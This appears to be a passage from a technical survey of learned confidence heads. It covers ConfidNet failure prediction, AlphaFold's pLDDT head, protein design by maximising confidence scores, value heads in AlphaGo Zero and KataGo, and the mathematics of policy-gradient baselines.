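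Choosing better images may explain only part of the module's advantage. Yoo and Kweon report that their method was the most accurate in every round on CIFAR-10. If that includes the first round, when the methods had only random images to train on, the module's gradient probably improved the trunk directly.

### The probability of the true class

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, argued that the top softmax probability is a poor way to find errors because it is by definition the largest probability, even when the answer is wrong. They proposed instead using the probability the classifier gives to the true class. If a classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.05 for a picture of a dog, the top probability is 0.9 and the true-class probability is 0.05. When the answer is correct, the two are equal, so switching to the true-class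 probability lowers only the scores of errors.

If the network gives the true class a probability above 1/2, no other class can have more, so the answer is right. If it gives the true class less than $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other class must have more than $1/K$, so the answer is wrong. Between these limits, the true-class probabilities of right and wrong answers can overlap, though Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap in practice.

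Of course, computing this score requires knowing the true class. Their head, ConfidNet, has to predict it from the image, using five layers on top of the classifier's last hidden activations and a squared-error loss. How much can it add to the softmax probabilities? Let $q_k$ be the softmax probability of class $k$, and $r_k$ the actual probability of that class given the activations. The best possible prediction of the true-class probability is

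$$\sum_k r_k q_k.$$

If the softmax probabilities are exactly right, then $r_k = q_k$ and the sum is $\sum_k q_k^2$, which can be computed without a head. A head on the same activations can therefore help only where the softmax probabilities are wrong. The head's output also differs somewhat from the probability that the classifier is correct. With two classes and accurate probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal output is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$, although the classifier is right 90% of the time.

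Corbière and colleagues train in two stages. They first freeze the whole classifier and train only the new layers. Then they copy the encoder (the trunk) and fine-tune the copy together with those layers. In this second stage, they lower the learning rate and disable dropout (the random switching-off of units) to keep the copy close to the original. The classifier keeps the original encoder, so its answers don't change.

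In the 2019 experiments, ConfidNet found errors better than the top softmax probability on all six combinations of dataset and network. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) repeated five of these combinations, with five runs each, in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*. Besides AUROC, they report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. If someone checks images starting from the lowest score, precision is the share of checked images that are errors, and AUPR averages this share over the course of finding every error. Checking images in random order gives an AUPR roughly equal to the classifier's error rate.

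| Dataset | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR, softmax | AUPR, ConfidNet | AUPR, ConfidNet trained on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, one-hidden-layer network | 0.973 | 0.979 | 0.473 | 0.597 | 0.382 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.361 | 0.455 | 0.319 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.462 | 0.486 | 0.432 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.530 |
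| CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.713 | 0.736 | 0.738 |

The benefit of fine-tuning a copy of the encoder varies by dataset. On MNIST with the convolutional network, the head reached an AUPR of 0.445 on the frozen encoder, and fine-tuning added only 0.01. On CIFAR-100, the head on the frozen encoder scored 0.713, the same as softmax, so the whole gain came from fine-tuning. In the 2019 figures for CIFAR-100, the head on the frozen encoder scored slightly higher than softmax (0.727 against 0.720), and fine-tuning raised its score to 0.737. The copy roughly doubles the computation, but Corbière and colleagues report that the method still predicts failures better than an ensemble of two classifiers.

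### Too few errors to learn from

A head learns from examples of errors, and a classifier that fits its training set almost perfectly makes very few of them there. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 95.56% of its training images but only 65.96% of held-out ones. With a tenth of the 50,000 images held out, that is about 2,000 errors among 45,000 training images and 1,700 among 5,000 held-out images. Training the head on the smaller set therefore barely hurt its performance, and AUPR rose slightly.

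On MNIST the classifier is more than 97% accurate on both sets, so a held-out tenth contains far fewer errors than the training set. On both MNIST networks and on SVHN, the head trained on held-out images detected errors less well than plain softmax (last column of the table). Holding out more images would help the head but leave fewer to train the classifier.

Errors on training images may also be unrepresentative of errors on new images. They remain even after hundreds of epochs of training on those images, whereas many errors on new images would not have occurred if the classifier had trained on them.

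The true-class probability eases the shortage because it is a graded target. Correct answers at 0.55 and 0.99 have the same correctness label, but the first was nearly an error, and the head can learn from that. On CIFAR-10, predicting the true-class probability gave an AUPR of 0.499, against 0.480 for cross-entropy on correctness labels and 0.440 for a ranking loss. Yoo and Kweon needed a ranking loss because their target moved during training. ConfidNet's classifier is frozen, so a ranking loss has no such benefit there and discards the size of the target.

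A graded target wasn't enough on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) found that heads trained with ConfidNet's loss or with cross-entropy classed nearly every answer as trustworthy, including the roughly 16% that were wrong. They attribute this to the complexity of the images and to correct examples far outnumbering incorrect ones. But these classifications depend on a fixed cut-off, so the heads may still have been good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

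### Trained heads against softmax

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test of ConfidNet in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, comparing it with other confidence scores on six datasets and several kinds of distribution shift. They conclude that no method from the literature beats softmax across a realistic range of failures. They prefer to measure performance by AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. AURC averages the error rate among accepted images over all possible cut-offs, so it depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how well the confidence score ranks the images.

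| Test images | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet | AURC × 1,000, softmax | AURC × 1,000, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no shift | 0.937 | 0.942 | 5.62 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 0.865 | 0.878 | 93.0 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100, no shift | 0.874 | 0.889 | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 0.771 | 0.784 | 230 | 232 |
| BREEDS (everyday objects and animals), no shift | 0.938 | 0.938 | 8.19 | 8.30 |
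| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 0.780 | 0.779 | 175 | 176 |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides), no shift | 0.892 | 0.956 | 10.1 | 5.04 |
| CAMELYON, other hospitals | 0.712 | 0.736 | 143 | 132 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), no shift | 0.891 | 0.708 | 62.3 | 143 |
| iWildCam, other locations | 0.903 | 0.779 | 69.5 | 144 |
| CIFAR-100 classifier, TinyImageNet classes | 0.843 | 0.914 | 321 | 285 |
| CIFAR-100 classifier, house numbers | 0.884 | 0.865 | 533 | 552 |

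ConfidNet's results in the table are better than the conclusion suggests. It ranks answers better than softmax on both CIFAR datasets and on CAMELYON, and about equally well on BREEDS. But it does so much worse on iWildCam that it would be unsafe to adopt without testing. The cause is unclear. Jaeger and colleagues trained the head for only eight epochs on iWildCam, compared with 220 on CIFAR, but four were enough on CAMELYON.

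On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet has the better AUROC but the worse AURC because its classifier was less accurate (73.3% against 75.1%). ConfidNet can't have caused this, since it leaves the classifier unchanged. Jaeger and colleagues decided separately for each method whether to train the classifier with dropout, and their choices differed. Their stronger softmax baseline averages 50 passes with dropout on, which also makes the classifier more accurate. It beats ConfidNet on AURC on both CIFAR datasets without distribution shift, but needs 50 passes at test time instead of two.

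Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to a few very confident errors, some of which are really labelling mistakes. They propose a measure called AUGRC, the average rate of undetected errors over all cut-offs:

$$(1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy. Replacing AURC with this measure changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets. For two scores on the same classifier, $a$ is the same, so the one with the higher AUROC always wins. This favours ConfidNet on CIFAR-10 and CAMELYON and does nothing to rescue it on iWildCam.

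A carelessly computed softmax baseline can also make a trained head look better by comparison. Computers round probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1, which erases the order among the most confident answers. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit ones. The effect was marginal for the convolutional networks in the table, and they tested ConfidNet only on convolutional networks.

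Better ranking did not always bring better calibration. On CAMELYON without shift, ConfidNet had a much higher AUROC than softmax but also a higher expected calibration error, 0.05 against 0.01. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ConfidNet had the lower calibration error, 0.11 against 0.16. When the CIFAR-10 classifier was given images of house numbers, which it could only misclassify, calibration error rose to 0.47 for ConfidNet and 0.57 for softmax, so neither score was usable as a probability.

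When the classes stay the same, comparing ConfidNet with softmax on ordinary held-out images is a reasonable guide to how they will compare under shift. Wherever ConfidNet ranked better than softmax on unshifted images in the table, it also did so on corrupted images, unseen subclasses or images from other hospitals. On iWildCam it ranked worse on both unshifted and shifted images. The comparison is a poor guide to new classes, where the same CIFAR-100 head beat softmax by 0.071 AUROC on TinyImageNet but trailed it by 0.019 on house numbers.

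*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that elaborate scores rarely detect errors better than softmax and its close relatives. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), top softmax probability, entropy, and a combination of softmax with distance between activations performed too similarly on CIFAR-10 to rank, although the experiment used only one training run and no shifted images.

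*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that softmax confidence misses some signs of error. Its score measures how typical an image's activations are of its class, including variation that barely affects the top softmax probability. Across five trunks, the score matched or improved on softmax's AUROC in 379 of 385 shifted test settings. The gains were largest on natural shifts, such as unusual photographs of familiar objects, and were larger where softmax did worse on ordinary validation images. Unlike ConfidNet, a typicality score doesn't have to learn from examples of errors, so it is less of a problem if the classifier makes almost no errors on its training set.

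## AlphaFold: a confidence head on a protein-structure network

AlphaFold outputs the positions of atoms. Unlike an image classifier's softmax probabilities, these positions don't include a confidence score, so Google DeepMind added a head to estimate how accurate they are. The head's scores now accompany more than 200 million predicted structures in a public database, according to *Fold or flop* (2026), a study of the quality of those predictions.

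### What the score estimates

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a *residue*. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but the order of the amino acids is already known for billions of proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape from the order. It also uses related sequences from other species, because residues that touch each other tend to mutate together over evolution. A trunk of 48 blocks processes this input, and a *structure module* turns the result into coordinates. In a blind test in 2020, the median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

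The head's score is called pLDDT, for "predicted local distance difference test". The test, lDDT, compares a prediction with a structure measured by experiment. For each residue, it takes the distances from that residue's central carbon atom to all the others within 15 Å in the measured structure. It then finds the share of these distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares. If a residue has 20 such distances, and the prediction reproduces 8 to within 0.5 Å, 14 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å, the shares are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The residue's lDDT is then 0.75, or 75 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

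pLDDT is an estimate of this number for a protein whose structure nobody has measured. A pLDDT of 75 therefore doesn't mean that the residue has a 75% chance of being in the right place. It means that the expected lDDT is 75, and calibration here means that residues with a score of 75 have an average lDDT of 75. EMBL-EBI, the European institute that teaches biologists to use the database, advises that above 90 both the backbone and the side chains are typically accurate, and that above 70 the backbone is usually correct.

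### Training the head of AlphaFold 2

The head is a small network that takes as input the structure module's final activations for one residue, a list of 384 numbers. AlphaFold has already predicted the structure by this point, so the head is more like one that reads a language model's finished answer than like P(IK).

The head gives a probability to each of 50 lDDT bins, each two points wide. During training, the bin containing the lDDT of the network's current prediction is the target for a cross-entropy loss. pLDDT is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities. This average discards the spread of the distribution, so a residue that is equally likely to score 55 or 95 gets the same pLDDT as one that is certain to score 75.

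Hayduk (2026), in *The Annotated AlphaFold2*, rebuilds the system in readable code and sets out the total loss for the main stage of training:

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{atoms}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{steps}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{distances}} + 2\,L_{\text{sequences}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{confidence}}$$

The first two terms penalise errors in the final structure and in the structure module's intermediate steps. The third trains the trunk to predict distances between residues, and the fourth trains it to fill in hidden parts of the related sequences. Training omits the confidence term for measured structures with a resolution worse than 3 Å, presumably because they are unreliable labels.

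This is joint training, since the head's gradient continues into the trunk, but the weight of 0.01 keeps its influence there small. The weight need not slow the head's own learning much, because an optimiser such as Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's gradients. The head's parameters receive gradients only from its own loss, so the factor of 0.01 largely cancels out for them. In the trunk, the larger losses determine the typical gradient size, so the factor does not cancel.

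The labels change as the structure predictions improve, which was a problem for Yoo and Kweon's module, but AlphaFold's head still produced useful scores. Its target has a fixed range, training continued until the network converged, and a single protein provides hundreds of graded labels. Because every residue has a degree of error, the shortage of errors that ConfidNet faced is much less of a problem.

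### How closely the score tracks accuracy

Jumper and colleagues tested the score on 10,795 protein chains that were published after the training data. The correlation between a chain's pLDDT and its measured lDDT was 0.76, and the best straight line through the data was

$$\text{lDDT} = 0.997 \times \text{pLDDT} - 1.17.$$

A chain with a pLDDT of 90 thus has an expected lDDT of 88.6, and one with 70 has 68.6. Overestimating by little more than one point on average is a good result for a head whose labels came from proteins that the trunk was also learning to predict. But with a correlation of 0.76, the score accounts for only about 58% of the variation in accuracy between chains, so an individual chain's lDDT can be well above or below the expected value.

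The test was also fairly easy, because about 70% of the chains had at least a short stretch that closely resembled a protein in the training set. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) compares pLDDT with accuracy for each of 2.76 million residues from 10,215 chains, and likewise describes the scores as well calibrated.

Some confident errors follow from the definition of the target. *Fold or flop* stresses that pLDDT reflects only local accuracy. Many proteins consist of several compact parts joined by flexible links. If the network folds two parts correctly but misplaces them relative to each other, most residues still have the right neighbours at the right distances. Their lDDT is high, so a high pLDDT estimates it correctly but is misleading about the accuracy of the whole protein. AlphaFold has other outputs for assessing the whole protein. One of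 them, pTM, estimates the accuracy of the overall shape, and it had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured value on the same 10,795 chains. The lDDT that AlphaFold 2's head learned to predict also uses only the central carbon atoms, so it does not penalize overlapping atoms.

A different kind of error arises when a protein has more than one shape. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, give the example of cereblon, which is open on its own and closes when it binds certain small molecules. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. A score for agreement with the measured structure is poorly defined here, because there are two measured structures to compare with.

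### Where AlphaFold 3 stops the gradient

AlphaFold 3 extends the method to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules. It replaces the structure module with a *diffusion* model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise in many small steps. With this change, training no longer produced finished structures for the confidence head to assess.

The confidence head needs to learn the error of a finished prediction, but a diffusion model trains on single steps, whose errors are different. In each step, the program adds noise to a known structure, and the network tries to recover the original in one pass. If the noise is light, the input still contains most of the answer, so the result looks far more accurate than anything the network could generate from scratch. If the noise is heavy, the best single guess is a blurred average of many possible structures.

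Abramson and colleagues therefore added a *mini-rollout* to training, a complete sampling run from noise to structure with larger steps than usual. A program computes the confidence head's training labels by comparing the resulting structure with the known one. OpenFold3, an open reproduction of the system (AlQuraishi Laboratory, 2026), uses 20 steps for this run and 200 for a full prediction. The head thus learns from rougher structures than those it later scores. This seems to do little harm on average, since Abramson and colleagues report that confidence tracks accuracy well on finished structures from a set of 8,856 recent complexes. However, these complexes too include relatives of the training proteins.

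The head takes as input the trunk's representations of the molecules and the distances between them in the sampled structure. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues explain in *Boltz-1*, which presents an open model based on AlphaFold 3, that AlphaFold 3 trains the head alongside the rest of the model but cuts all gradients from the confidence task to the rest. The cut has to cover both inputs. If only the trunk's representations had a stop-gradient, gradients from the loss could still reach the trunk through the sampled coordinates and every denoising step. The AlQuraishi Laboratory prevents this by running the sampler with gradients switched off, which also saves a great deal of memory.

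Without the gradient cut, training could lower the confidence loss either by improving the head's error estimates or by making the rest of the network produce structures whose errors are easier to estimate, but which are not necessarily better. AlphaFold 2 allowed the second, with the confidence loss weighted at 0.01, and AlphaFold 3 prevents it. The structure losses still change the trunk while the head trains on it, as with Ni and colleagues' head for language models.

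Comparing the two AlphaFolds can't show how much the cut helps or hurts, because nearly everything else changed too. AlphaFold 3's head is also much larger, with four layers of the type used in the trunk, which may compensate for a trunk that isn't trained to predict confidence. Boltz-1 goes further and trains its confidence model, which has a full trunk of its own, separately from the structure model. Wohlwend and colleagues say this separation let them experiment on each part independently. They treat the confidence task as fine-tuning the structure model's trunk layers, much as Corbière and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the classifier's encoder.

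AlphaFold 3's standard procedure generates 25 structures and picks one by confidence. For antibodies bound to their targets, Abramson and colleagues found that the chosen structure kept improving as they increased the number of random starting points from 5 to 1,000, with five structures from each. At least in this case, the confidence score remained useful for choosing among thousands of structures. Their ranking formula combines confidence with penalties for overlapping atoms and, on one benchmark, for molecules with the wrong handedness. Even with that penalty, 4.4% of the predictions on that benchmark had handedness errors.

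### Designing proteins by raising the score

Protein designers search for a sequence that gets a high confidence score from the network, rather than using the score to choose among structures for a given protein.

In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) set out to design rings of identical protein chains. They started from a random sequence, gave AlphaFold 2 several copies of it, and computed a loss from pLDDT, pTM and the symmetry of the predicted ring. A Monte Carlo search then changed the sequence step by step to reduce the loss, while AlphaFold's weights stayed fixed. Within a few hundred steps, the search usually found a sequence for which AlphaFold predicted a symmetric ring with high confidence.

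Wicky and colleagues chose 150 designs with both pLDDT and pTM above 0.7 (on a scale of 0 to 1) and tried to make them in bacteria. Almost none yielded a meaningful amount of soluble protein. Of the few that were marginally soluble, none had both the right number of chains and the right kind of internal structure. The team suspects that the search had overfitted, finding sequences that raise AlphaFold's confidence but have unrealistic physical properties. They compare these sequences with the unrealistic images that researchers produce by maximising an activation in an image classifier.

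They then kept the predicted backbones and replaced the sequences. For this they used ProteinMPNN, a network that proposes sequences for a given backbone. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (2022) reports the same approach for rescuing other failed designs. Each backbone received 24 to 48 new sequences, and AlphaFold checked whether they would fold into the intended ring. Of the 96 redesigned proteins that the team tested,

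- 71 were produced at high levels, with a median yield of 247 mg per litre of culture, compared with 9 mg for the original designs;
- 50 had a size consistent with the intended ring;
- at least 21 had the right number of chains according to a more exact measurement of their mass.

The team also solved seven crystal structures, and the median deviation from the design was only 0.6 Å.

The backbones were therefore good. The search had raised the score partly by finding shapes that real proteins can adopt and partly by finding sequences that exploited quirks of the network. Despite the 150 failures, AlphaFold's confidence has some value on proteins unlike any in nature, because AlphaFold was also confident about the redesigned sequences, and many of those worked.

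### What an independent filter adds

Wicky and colleagues also ran the sequences through RF2, an updated version of another structure predictor, RoseTTAFold. RF2 did not confidently predict the intended structure for most of the original sequences, but it did for almost all of those redesigned with ProteinMPNN. Checking with this second network would therefore have flagged most of the failures before laboratory testing. It would have been much less help in choosing among the redesigned proteins, because almost all of them passed, yet only about half of those tested had a size consistent with the design.

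*Overconfident*, from the biotechnology company A-Alpha Bio, reaches a similar conclusion about proteins designed to bind a target. It finds that confidence scores from structure predictors filter out many non-binders but also let many through. The scores do not reliably rank binding strength, and they are especially poor at capturing the effect of changing a single residue. BindCraft (2025), a pipeline for designing binders, also optimises sequences through AlphaFold and then filters them, so false positives matter there too.

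It is hard to say how much of the improvement in Wicky and colleagues' experiment came from filtering, because every successful protein had a new sequence from ProteinMPNN, and the team didn't test original sequences that RF2 accepted or redesigned ones that no network had checked. The redesign probably accounts for most of the improvement, since the filter for the new sequences was AlphaFold, whose score had just failed badly.

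AlphaFold could serve as a filter again because the new sequences did not come from a search against its score. ProteinMPNN generated a few dozen sequences per backbone, and AlphaFold only accepted or rejected them, whereas the original search had run AlphaFold hundreds of times and used each result to choose the next change. The same network can therefore still be a useful filter if the candidates come from another source. A different network helps most when the candidates come from a search against the first one, but it may share some of the first network's errors, particularly if both were trained on the same public structures.

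### Changed inputs and a fixed trunk

Protein design resembles reinforcement learning on a confidence score because both reward whatever raises the score. In Wicky and colleagues' search, however, the trunk and the head were both frozen, so any given sequence would have received the same score before and after. Only the choice of sequences changed, so there was no drift in the sense used for language models. The failures show how far scores can diverge from the truth through a search over inputs alone.

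Training a language model on scores from its own activations also changes the trunk. Drift could then make the problem worse, but training could also make the policy better at the task itself, whereas a designer's search can't improve AlphaFold. The 150 failed designs show only what can go wrong while the trunk stays fixed.

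## Value heads: predicting success from the policy's own network

A value head is a value function that shares the policy's trunk. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, its output estimates the probability of success, which makes it a confidence head. Unlike a probe on a frozen trunk, it keeps training on new outcomes as the policy improves. Depending on the algorithm, its output also helps determine which actions to reinforce, or how strongly, so an error in the head can affect what the policy learns.

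### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) presents AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to predict the winner. AlphaGo Zero uses a single network with two outputs: a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, and a value $v$ between −1 and 1. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so the estimated chance of winning is $(v+1)/2$.

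Before each move in its training games, the program searches ahead with 1,600 simulations. Each one follows promising moves to a new position, where the network estimates $v$, and this estimate enters the running average of every move along the path. The search returns more often to moves with high averages, and the program picks its move according to the number of visits. Training then reduces the loss

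$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result of the game, $\pi_a$ is the move's share of the search visits, and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. A quarter of the first term is the Brier score of the estimated chance of winning. Both heads send gradients into the trunk, with equal weight, so this is joint training. The examples come from the latest 500,000 games, which keeps the value head's labels close to the current policy.

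The program also uses the value as a confidence score, resigning a game when the search value falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the team had it play 10% of its training games to the end regardless of the value, and kept false alarms (games it could have won had it not resigned) below 5%. These games were needed to check the score, because a resigned game doesn't show whether the program could have won.

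Silver and colleagues tested whether sharing a trunk helps by training combined and separate policy and value networks on the same fixed set of self-play games. Combining them slightly lowered accuracy at predicting professionals' moves but reduced the error in predicting who won professional games. It also made the program about 600 Elo stronger, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 97% of games. They attribute the gain partly to speed, since one network takes less computation to run than two, but mainly to the trunk learning a representation that has to support predicting both moves and winners. The lower value error supports the second explanation, whereas playing strength at five seconds per move depends on both.

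Because the games were fixed, the comparison can't show whether the value loss disturbs a policy that is still producing its own training data. The balance between the losses also depends on the data. When the team trained the same architecture on human games, they cut the weight of the value loss to 0.01 to avoid overfitting to the results, since each game offers many moves to learn from but only one result. AlphaFold 2 gives its confidence loss the same weight.

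### A blind spot in KataGo's win estimate

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a similar network and also learns from self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network but not see its weights. The games followed the normal rules.

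| Positions KataGo searched per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players. The opponent loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by capturing a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo's network wrongly evaluates as safe.

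For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99%. It often collapsed only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues also measured the cross-entropy between the game results and KataGo's estimates when it searched 4,096 positions. In lost games, the cross-entropy stayed well above its level in ordinary self-play until 40 to 50 moves before the end. An estimate of 99% in a lost game gives a cross-entropy of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for an estimate of 50%. The opponent's value head, which had trained on games of this kind, gave less confident estimates that changed more gradually.

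The policy head doesn't propose a defence, and the value head's estimate doesn't reflect KataGo's need for one. The value head's training labels probably explain much of this, because they came from games between copies of KataGo. If neither copy detects that the group is vulnerable, the group survives, and its owner usually goes on to win. An estimate of 99% could then be accurate for self-play but badly wrong against this opponent. The search can reinforce the error, because it favours moves that lead to highly valued positions, and the policy is trained to imitate the search. Only game results can correct the value of an overrated position, and in self-play those results depend on the same blind spot.

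Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed only by a stone that completed the ring. Clear differences appeared in a few channels of layer 26, but not in earlier layers, and later training against the attack mainly changed the same channels. This is consistent with a flaw in the shared trunk's representation, which both heads use. But a separate value network trained on the same games would have been trained on the same misleading labels, and nobody has tested whether it would do better.

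Fresh labels only partly fixed the weakness. KataGo's developers began starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings, and KataGo soon beat the original opponent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained a new opponent that won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also put KataGo through nine rounds of training against successive opponents. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the final version, still won 81% of games against it when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

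Most of the reliable new attacks used variations on the same ring, and humans find these variations about equally easy to handle. Replacing KataGo's convolutional trunk with a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore think self-play is the likely remaining cause. A value head can keep training on current results and still be wrong wherever the policy's own games don't expose the error.

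### Interference between the two objectives

Training both heads through one trunk has drawbacks that AlphaGo Zero's comparison couldn't measure. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) point out that someone has to choose how to weight the two losses, and that with any weighting, progress on one objective can set back the other. A shared network also practically forces both heads to train on the same data the same number of times, even though they benefit from different amounts of training. With PPO, three passes over each batch of experience worked best. Once they separated the two kinds of training, a single pass was nearly always enough for the policy, while extra training on value targets kept helping up to about six passes.

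Their algorithm, PPG, alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the policy and the value function train in separate networks. In the auxiliary phase, an additional value head on the policy network trains on the same value targets, and its gradient flows into the policy's trunk. A penalty on changes to the action probabilities keeps the policy's behaviour close to what it was. This head is used only to improve the trunk, not for its predictions. On Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments, PPG needed less experience than PPO in nearly every one, even though the PPO baseline already had a near-optimal balance between its losses. Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that interference was again the cause.

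This is a weaker case against sharing than it first appears. Cobbe and colleagues found that sharing features between the policy and value function was critical in Procgen, though they note that it is often unnecessary when the inputs are simpler than images. They also tried PPG with a single network, applying a stop-gradient to the value head during the policy phase and removing it during the auxiliary phase. This worked almost as well as two networks, with roughly half the parameters. So most of the harm seems to come from value gradients that reach the trunk while the policy is training, and a stop-gradient during that phase can prevent it. Yoo and Kweon applied a similar stop-gradient to their loss-prediction module, but never removed it.

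Training a value head on a shared trunk can do more damage to a pretrained language model than to a network that starts from random weights, because the pretrained model already has useful abilities. A new value head makes large errors at first, and without a stop-gradient those errors change the trunk. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to write summaries, with a reward from a separate model of human preferences. They gave the value function its own parameters so that its updates would not partially destroy the pretrained policy early in training, and they cite an ablation in support. This also let them start the value function as a copy of the reward model, which had already learned to judge summaries, but it required training another full-sized network.

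Sharing doesn't always ruin a pretrained model. In Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues' *CRYSTAL* (2023), one language model serves as the policy, the value function and the source of the reward, with a new value head added before reinforcement learning. It needed 129 GiB of memory and 7 seconds per training iteration, compared with 153 GiB and 11 seconds for an earlier system with separate networks. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on commonsense questions by about half a percentage point. But Liu and colleagues also kept training the model on correct answers between rounds of reinforcement learning, which may have protected the trunk. They didn't test a separate value network, so interference could still have reduced the gain.

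### Why a baseline gives no incentive to raise the score

In language-model training, the value estimate usually serves as a *baseline*, a number the algorithm subtracts from the reward before updating the policy. If the policy gets a question right 90% of the time, another right answer counts as $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and a wrong one as $-0.9$. Subtracting the baseline is meant to make updates less noisy by crediting an answer for being better than usual rather than for belonging to an easy question.

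Subtracting a confidence score from the reward sounds as though it should affect what the policy learns to do about that score. On average it doesn't, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled answer. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $R(x,y)$ the reward. The expected reward on this question is $J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) R(x,y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

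$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

Training can estimate the right-hand side from sampled answers. Now replace $R$ with $R - b$, where $b$ depends only on the question. The term this removes from the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\left[b\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0,$$

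because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. The result also holds for a random $b$, as long as it is independent of the sampled answer once the question is given. Doubling every baseline would therefore leave the expected update unchanged, although it could make individual updates noisier. The policy has no incentive to raise the score, as it would if the score were part of the reward.

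The algorithm must also treat $b$ as a constant by applying a stop-gradient. If the head shares the policy's trunk and the gradient of the policy loss flows through $b$, the update can change the score directly.

Suppose instead that the baseline comes from a head that reads the sampled answer, so that it becomes $b(y)$. The removed term is then $\sum_y b(y) \nabla \pi(y \mid x)$, which is the gradient of the average score and generally isn't zero. The update now follows

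$$\nabla\left(\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[b(y)]\right),$$

with the head itself held constant, so it trains the policy both to earn reward and to produce answers with *low* confidence scores.

A policy with only two possible answers shows how much damage this can do. Let it give the right answer with probability $p = \text{sigmoid}(\theta)$ and the wrong one otherwise. The derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$ for the right answer and $-p$ for the wrong one. If the head scores them $b_r$ and $b_w$, the expected update is

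$$p(1-b_r)(1-p) + (1-p)(0-b_w)(-p) = p(1-p)\left[1 - (b_r - b_w)\right].$$

A head that is better at judging finished answers is a worse baseline for them, because the policy's update shrinks as the gap between the head's scores for right and wrong answers grows. If the two scores are equal, the policy learns at full speed, whatever the score. If the head gives 0.9 to the right answer and 0.1 to the wrong one, the update shrinks to a fifth of its full size. With a perfect head, learning stops.

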